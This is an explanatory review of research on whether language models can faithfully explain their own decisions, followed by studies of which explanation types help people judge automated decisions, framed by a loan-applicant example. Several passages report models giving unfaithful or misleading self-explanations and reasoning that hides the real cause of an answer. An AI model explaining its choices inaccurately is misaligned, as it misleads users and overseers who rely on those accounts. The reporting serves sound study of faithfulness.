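Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked language models for counterfactual explanations of their own predictions. They used three simple tasks:

- whether someone earns more than $50,000, given their age and education;
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors;
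- whether someone has heart disease, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could try them all and map each model's full decision boundary. For every input, they asked the model to change the figures so that it would give the other answer. They then gave it the changed figures in a new conversation to see whether it gave that answer.

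The models tested were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. When they were free to make any change, they nearly always flipped their own prediction, but they usually changed far more than necessary. When o3 had to make a house expensive enough to flip its prediction, 46% of the time it proposed the largest house the task allowed. This is like telling our applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of 200,000 and no debt.

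When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often changed too little. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that flipped the prediction fell from 97% to 36%, averaged over the seven models. This is like telling our applicant she needed a thousand less debt, when that would have raised her score under the old formula only from 14 to 14.8. This mistake is more harmful than asking for too much, because she might pay off the thousand, apply again and still be rejected.

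The table shows o3's results. Overshoot is how much further than necessary its successful changes went, as a share of the greatest possible distance between two inputs.

| Task | Overshoot when free to make any change | Overshoot when asked for the smallest | Found the smallest change when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16% | 2% | 26.2% |
| House prices | 42% | 1% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 50% | 2% | 17.5% |

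No model found the smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91.4% of Llama's failed counterfactuals failed every time, so unstable answers could not explain most of the failures. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, since o3 and the DeepSeek models compared distances almost perfectly. The models did not seem to be trying to predict their own behaviour. In 30 samples of its reasoning, the larger DeepSeek model never explicitly considered whether its own answer would change, and it often wrote as if another model had made the prediction. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues note that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

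*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on text. Ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with between 1 and 72 billion weights, judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then had to flip its own judgement by editing the text as little as possible. Larger models were much better at this. With the plainest prompt, the smallest Llama model flipped its judgement of 3% of the film reviews, and the largest flipped 82%. Across all settings, each doubling of a model's size added about 12 percentage points to the flip rate.

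The large models did better than those in the earlier study partly because the test was easier. In one example, a review calls a film dull and predictable, and the edited version calls it engaging and enjoyable, which crosses the boundary by a wide margin. Changing only one of the words might have been enough, but a text has too many possible edits to find the smallest one, so the researchers measured only how similar the two versions were.

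Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking models to list the words behind their judgement before editing them. In 15 of 20 settings, the edits then matched the evidence that people had marked in the text more closely than with the other prompts. They conclude that this prompt makes explanations look more human but less faithful. The evidence for lower faithfulness is mixed. Flip rates were lower in 13 settings than with a prompt that kept the original judgement in the conversation. Compared with the plain prompt, they were higher in 11 settings and lower in 9, though they fell on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models.

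### What an explanation lets others predict

A model that can't locate its decision boundary may still be able to describe what it looks for. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests this by measuring simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs. The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
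2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer but not the explanation. It predicts what the first model would answer about a similar patient, who differs in one or two features.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation in view.
4. The first model answers the question about the similar patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The researchers summarise the results with a measure called normalised simulatability gain:

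gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them. The gain is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of its errors. A gain of 1 would mean that they removed all of its errors, and a negative gain would mean that they increased them.

The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and 7,000 pairs of questions on topics such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Five models served as predictors, four of them also among the 18. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is 35% of the possible improvement. Gains increased steadily with size in the Qwen family, but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models.

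Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one from a model with no information about the first model's workings. To check this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations gave gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, depending on the family, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage was consistent but small. In the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7%, nearly nine-tenths as large, with other models' explanations.

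The gains also depended on the predictors. Without explanations, they predicted too often that the answer would change. One wrongly predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 18%. The two strongest predictors improved by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others, because they were already more accurate without explanations.

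In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave several language models explanations of text classifiers and asked them to predict the classifiers' outputs. Most of the models relied mainly on working out the right label for themselves. In one test, the models had to predict whether a classifier would label a biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. They scored the same whether the explanation linked "dentist" to teeth and dental degrees or merely contrasted it with professors and PhDs. Normalised gain subtracts the predictor's score without the explanation, so working out the label can't produce a gain by itself. But a low gain could mean either that the explanation was poor or that the predictor ignored it.

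#### Explanations that mislead

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, between 5% and 15% of self-explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the same principle required the car to continue, but the model chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

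The average gain was lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest on predicting diabetes, at 43%. Some small models' explanations of moral choices made predictions worse than no explanation. When the models predicted incomes, highly misleading explanations were more common if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age, so the explanations did not seem to be masking social bias in every case. The researchers think most of the errors arose because the models had difficulty describing how they used the most relevant information.

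### When people make the predictions

Explanations may help language models more than they help people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers read GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and predicted its answers to variations on them. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

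Language models that did the same kind of task improved by about 30 percentage points if they were weak predictors and 15 if they were strong ones. They agreed with the human volunteers only about 60% of the time, which limits what their results can show about users.

The volunteers also wrote down how they reached their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question, but some were persuasive without being informative. One volunteer read an explanation in which GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that it would class police work as dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how an explanation can lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

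### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

Most of these tests use short questions with only a few factors that could matter. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. An AI agent found examples, edited the prompts and ran the model again to see which edits changed the behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although it did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

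When the researchers ran the same search on models that write out their reasoning, they found many cases where even that reasoning did not make the cause easy to predict, and some where it was unfaithful. They also tested whether three tools that read a network's internal activity could help other models predict if a particular edit would change the behaviour of Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-27B. None of the tools helped predictors from any of the three model families tested.

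### Why the results differ

A self-explanation can describe what matters to a model without giving the exact point at which its decisions change. Suppose the lender's language model makes the same decisions as the old formula and gives our applicant the explanation "Your debt is too high for your income." A reader could correctly predict from this that she would have got the loan with a debt of 2 thousand, so the explanation would do well in a test of simulatability. But the reader could not work out from it that a debt of 8 thousand, which would have given her a score of 19.6, would still have been too high.

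A model with this kind of rough self-knowledge could easily produce a counterfactual by cutting the debt to zero, but would have to guess the smallest cut that would work. Mayne and colleagues found this pattern. Similarly, large models can flip their judgement of a film review if they can identify that the word "dull" counted against it, even if they can't identify how much.

The mistake about the function is harder to explain because its cause was not obvious. A question about a patient lists every feature that could matter, so a model has a fair chance of picking out the important ones, but few people or models would think that a misleading name caused a mistake in arithmetic. Results also vary widely between cases, so explanations can remove a third of a predictor's errors overall and still badly mislead it about a moral choice.

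Newer models may do better. The boundary test used models from 2024 and 2025, and the newest models in the largest study of simulatability were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models. But greater ability alone may not be enough, because the more capable models in the boundary test did not clearly do better than the others.

### Training models to explain themselves

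Developers could also train models to give faithful explanations. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted a word or a hint into a question and checked whether it changed the model's answer. Suppose the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to help. If inserting the word "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention that word, but it should leave the word out if the answer stays the same. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that followed this rule.

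The measure of success was the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. If half the insertions change the answer, a model that mentions 80% of those and 20% of the rest scores 0.6. Mentioning every insertion, or none, does not raise the score. Llama and Qwen both started near zero. After training on random words, Llama reached 0.54 and Qwen 0.40. After training on hints such as a teacher's opinion of the right answer, they reached 0.66 and 0.61.

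The researchers also trained versions of the models to identify whether an insertion had changed their answer. These versions learned to do so, but their explanations still did not mention the insertion. A model can therefore have usable information about its own behaviour that its explanations leave out.

The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but much less to new kinds of insertion. Llama scored only 0.18 on hints after training on random words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer. Some of the improvement may also not be real, because Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions mattered before training and did not check again as the models changed. They acknowledge that the models' decisions may have drifted towards those old results, which would raise the scores without making the explanations more accurate. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which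 may be less informative.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to predict how edits would affect the models' own behaviour. This ability carried over to new behaviours and new sources of prompts. Training models to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. Users need open-ended explanations when they don't know what to ask about, because a yes-or-no prediction only covers causes they have already thought of.

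### Do the tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions that fail for language models. The first is that models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way, which is hard to apply when one model can give different answers to the same question. The second is that similar inputs get similar answers if the reasoning is similar, but removing a comma can change a language model's answer. The third is that each part of an input contributes separately, so that removing it shows how much it mattered. But a language model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training, and may still classify a review as positive after every word that expresses an opinion is removed.

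These are good reasons to test carefully, but they don't make testing useless. Researchers can measure the effect of randomness by asking the same question many times. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimates that even a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of only 78% for Qwen3-32B, because the model's answers varied. The model's explanations achieved 36%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall. Using real patients' records instead of deleting words avoids unnatural inputs. If a model makes the same judgement without the words it cited, that counts against its explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues accept.

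They propose judging self-explanations by whether they help people make informed decisions and act on them. For example, a medical system could give the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. She can evaluate these arguments without assuming that they describe the model's reasoning. This works better for a doctor with her own knowledge of the case than for our applicant, who wants to know why the lender's model treated her as it did. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

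The lender can check some self-explanations before it sends them. If its language model writes that 7.5 thousand less debt would have changed the decision, the lender can rerun the application with that change several times in new conversations. If the model cites a similar applicant, the lender can look for that person in its records, although finding them would not show that the earlier case influenced the decision.

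## Which types of explanation help people most?

Once the lender has checked that its explanations are true, it still has to choose which type to give. Separate experiments on counterfactuals and on examples can't show which helps people more, because their tasks and participants differ. In a fair comparison, similar people do the same task with the same system, and only the explanation varies.

### What counts as helping

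The answer also depends on what researchers measure. The table lists the usual measures, with a test of each that the lender could run.

| Measure | A test the lender could run |
|---|---|
| Predicting the system | Ask an applicant what the model would decide about someone else |
| Spotting errors | Ask an officer which recommendations are wrong |
| Decision accuracy | Count how many of the officer's final decisions are right |
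| Reliance on wrong advice | Count how many wrong recommendations he follows |
| Judged fairness | Ask an applicant how fair the decision was |
| Satisfaction | Ask her how much she liked the explanation |

The same explanation can improve one of these and worsen another. Suppose a model recommends approval or refusal for 100 applications, and 80 of its recommendations are right. Without explanations, the officer follows 60 of the right recommendations and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so he makes 72 correct decisions. With explanations, he follows 72 of the right recommendations and rejects 8 of the wrong ones, so he makes 80 correct decisions. His accuracy has improved, but he now accepts 12 of the model's errors instead of 8, and he would be just as accurate if he always followed the model.

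Predicting a system is also a different skill from deciding with its help. The officer has to know the model's rule, including its mistakes, to predict what it will do, but to decide well he has to know when the rule is wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments from 2020 in which Buçinca and colleagues tested the same kind of system on both tasks. The results on prediction did not carry over to real decisions, and people's opinions of the system did not predict how well they decided.

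### Which explanations make a decision seem fair?

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote fictional automated decisions about matters such as loans, promotions and car insurance. All of them went against the person concerned. The researchers explained them in four ways:

- **Feature attribution:** an applicant's existing debts count for minus 7.
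- **Counterfactual:** the applicant would have got the loan with £2,000 more income.
- **Case-based:** Sarah doesn't qualify for the cheapest car insurance, because Claire, a driver much like her, had an accident the following year.
- **Group statistics:** the explanation gives figures for people of the same age, sex or occupation.

In interviews with 19 people, some objected to the case-based explanations. One pointed out that a person would not necessarily do badly in a job just because someone else had. The researchers then ran two online experiments. In one, 325 people each judged 12 decisions. They were split into five equal groups, four of which saw one type of explanation each, while the fifth saw none. The type had little effect on how just the decisions seemed, apart from a couple of differences, one of them about loans. In the other experiment, 65 people saw all four types side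 by side, as if four lenders or insurers had turned down the same person. They thought the process less fair when the explanation was case-based, most consistently in comparison with counterfactuals.

Case-based explanations may therefore seem unfair mainly to people who have seen other types of explanation. Our applicant would normally get one letter from one lender, so their situation is closer to the first experiment.

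A decision can also seem fair when it isn't. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested whether explanations help people notice discrimination. They trained a simple model on the COMPAS records of reoffending and recruited 160 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw one of the same four types of explanation and rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. In two of the six, changing only the defendant's race would have changed the prediction.

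Case-based explanations again got somewhat lower ratings than feature weights and group statistics, though the differences were only marginally significant (p = .06 and .08). People rated the two race-dependent predictions as less fair than the others. Counterfactuals understandably widened this gap significantly more than feature weights did (p = .02), since they stated outright that the defendant would have got a different prediction if he had been white. Case-based explanations seemed to widen the gap too (p = .07). They often gave the share of matching people in the records who had the predicted outcome, and for these borderline predictions that share was low.

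The counterfactual about race lowered fairness ratings only among people who already thought it unfair to use race. A third of all participants thought it fair or had no firm view. A lender that chose the explanation its customers rated fairest could end up with the one that best conceals discrimination.

### Rules against examples

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2020) compared rule-based and example-based explanations using several measures. Participants imagined they had diabetes and had to choose an insulin dose with a system's advice. A rule might state that the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. The example-based explanation described a similar day when the same advice had proved correct, and a different day when the other advice had proved correct. Both explanations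 were contrastive, but only the rule stated where the advice changed.

In the first experiment, 45 people practised on 18 situations and then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones. Those who had seen rules were much better at naming the factor that decided the advice (p < .001), but no better at predicting the advice. They also felt they understood the system better than people who had seen no explanation. However, how well people thought they understood the system was almost unrelated to how well they predicted its advice (correlation −.007).

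The second experiment had another 45 participants, and the advice was wrong a third of the time. Participants found out during practice which decisions had been right, so they could learn when to distrust the system. People who saw either type of explanation followed the advice more often than people who saw none, but their decisions were no more accurate. The researchers had expected examples to be more persuasive than rules, but the difference was not quite significant (p = .068). With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two types.

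### Features, similar cases and counterfactuals

A larger comparison suggests that the best type depends on what people already know. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, gave 782 people the task of predicting whether defendants would reoffend, and 561 people the task of predicting which trees grow in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants had said they knew more about the first subject. Each person made 32 predictions, saw the model's prediction after each one, and could then change their answer. The five groups saw:

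- no explanation;
- how important each feature was to the model in general;
- how much each feature contributed to the prediction in question;
- the most similar training cases;
- a counterfactual.

Wang and Yin wanted explanations to help people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it when it was right but not when it was wrong. On the forest task, many explanations met none of these aims. On the reoffending task, explanations showing each feature's contribution met more of them than the other types did. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve people's judgement of when to trust the model, although they had helped people predict it. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a later paper that adds a third experiment, reports the same advantage for feature contributions when the model was more complex.

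Earlier cases have helped people more in other tasks. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, 501 people decided whether to pick mushrooms with the help of an image classifier. Some saw which parts of the photograph had mattered to the classifier, others similar photographs, and others the concepts it had detected. Similar photographs improved decisions most. This makes sense, because someone who knows nothing about mushrooms can still see whether two of them look alike, whereas a highlighted patch of stem only helps someone who knows what to look for.

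An explanation can improve people's accuracy even when its content doesn't help them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. Showing people similar texts or highlights from LIME reliably improved their decisions, but so did highlighting random words. The random highlights contained no information about how the system worked, so they must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making people look harder or follow the system more.

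### Do newer studies agree?

An ordinary counterfactual gives one point beyond the decision boundary, while an interval counterfactual gives a range. An interval counterfactual could tell our applicant that any debt up to 7.5 thousand would have got her the loan. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 236 people to see interval counterfactuals, ordinary counterfactuals, feature importance scores or no explanation while they estimated house prices with an AI's help.

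Only the people who saw intervals were significantly better at estimating prices than those who saw no explanation. When they later had to choose between their own judgement and the AI's, they also picked the AI's more often. This was sensible because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves.

Röber and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that intervals are clearly superior and improve understanding of the model. Ordinary counterfactuals narrowly missed significance (p = .079), and the differences between the three types were not significant. In this part of the study, they measured understanding by how accurately people estimated house prices. When they asked people to predict the AI's own estimate, a more direct test of understanding, no type of explanation made a significant difference.

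*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, all on choosing between options. People given both an AI's advice and an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people given the advice alone by only 0.09. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, adding explanations to advice would raise it by about 0.9 of a point. Even this may be an overestimate, because the gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05, which was not statistically significant, in those with a low risk.

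| Type of explanation | Gain over advice alone (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Case-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Feature attribution is the only type with a significant gain, which fits Wang and Yin's results. But the three types did not differ significantly (p = .49), and the intervals for the other two are so wide that either could be better than feature attribution or do some harm. The comparison is also partly across different studies, so it is weaker evidence than one large experiment with all three types would be.

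Haag's analysis confirms van der Waa and colleagues' finding that explanations add little to the accuracy of decisions. It doesn't show whether explanations help in other ways, because Haag left out experiments in which people predicted what the model would do or received explanations only after finishing a task, to help them learn. Contrasts with a predicted foil, for example, improved learning without improving decisions made with the AI's help. The analysis also doesn't cover judged fairness, or contextual and scientific explanations.

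Most experiments with language model assistants have not compared these types of explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, for example, compares arguments for an answer with arguments on both sides. That comparison is useful, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether an assistant should offer a counterfactual or an earlier case.

### When an explanation helps

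Haag suggests that an explanation works when it suits the task. In Lukas-Valentin Herm's study of medical images, some explanations gave the reasons the system had classified an image as it did, while others described the whole model or hypothetical changes. People performed better with the first kind and found it less effort to use. Hypothetical changes are of little use to someone sorting images quickly, but an applicant planning her next application needs to know what would happen if her figures changed.

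A harder task can also make the explanation matter less. In half of the trials where people chose between themselves and the AI, Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten facts about the house. Most people then chose the AI regardless of which explanation they had seen, and the advantage of intervals disappeared.

The effect also depends on whether the system is right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared several kinds of explanation, including some by human experts, and found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct. The mushroom experiment had more encouraging results: explanations were particularly effective when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one. A photograph of a poisonous mushroom that looks just like the one in the basket gives such a reason,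 but a list of numbers may not if it looks much the same for right and wrong outputs.

An explanation can't help people who don't read it. Spillner and colleagues asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Most also saw a feature attribution, shown as highlighting, text or a bar chart. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations, and 87% of the people shown this instruction missed it. In 45% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

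The participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards, about the same as the AI's own 73%, so they were not simply clicking at random. They also read selectively, taking roughly half as long over the final choice when the AI's suggestion matched their first answer. It had matched the first answer of every person who missed the hidden instruction. An officer who reads explanations only when he disagrees with the model will not catch the mistakes that they both make.

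### Participants with nothing at stake

A fair objection is that most of these participants had no personal connection to the decision and were paid a few dollars. Dodge and colleagues paid $3 for a task that took 18 minutes on average. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their participants faced no consequences and could not appeal or ask for a human review, as a real applicant might. Van der Waa and colleagues recruited people without diabetes because patients' own experience might have affected the results. Yet Wang and Yin's experiments suggest that such experience partly determines whether an explanation helps.

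Random assignment makes every group equally casual, so a difference found between two types of explanation is still real. But researchers may miss other differences, because if hardly anyone reads the explanations, all types will look equally useless. This may explain some of the small effects in Haag's analysis.

Another reply is that people at work are often hurried too. An officer who handles dozens of applications a day may read explanations much as Spillner and colleagues' participants did, so the laboratory results are probably a reasonable guide in his case.

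These experiments are a poorer guide to what would help our applicant. She has one decision to think about, it affects her own life, and she may read the letter several times. She also wants things the experiments did not measure, such as getting an error corrected or a loan approved next time. A lender could test which explanation helps applicants like her more by randomly sending those it refuses either a counterfactual or a comparable earlier case, then counting how many successfully challenge a mistake and how many later qualify.
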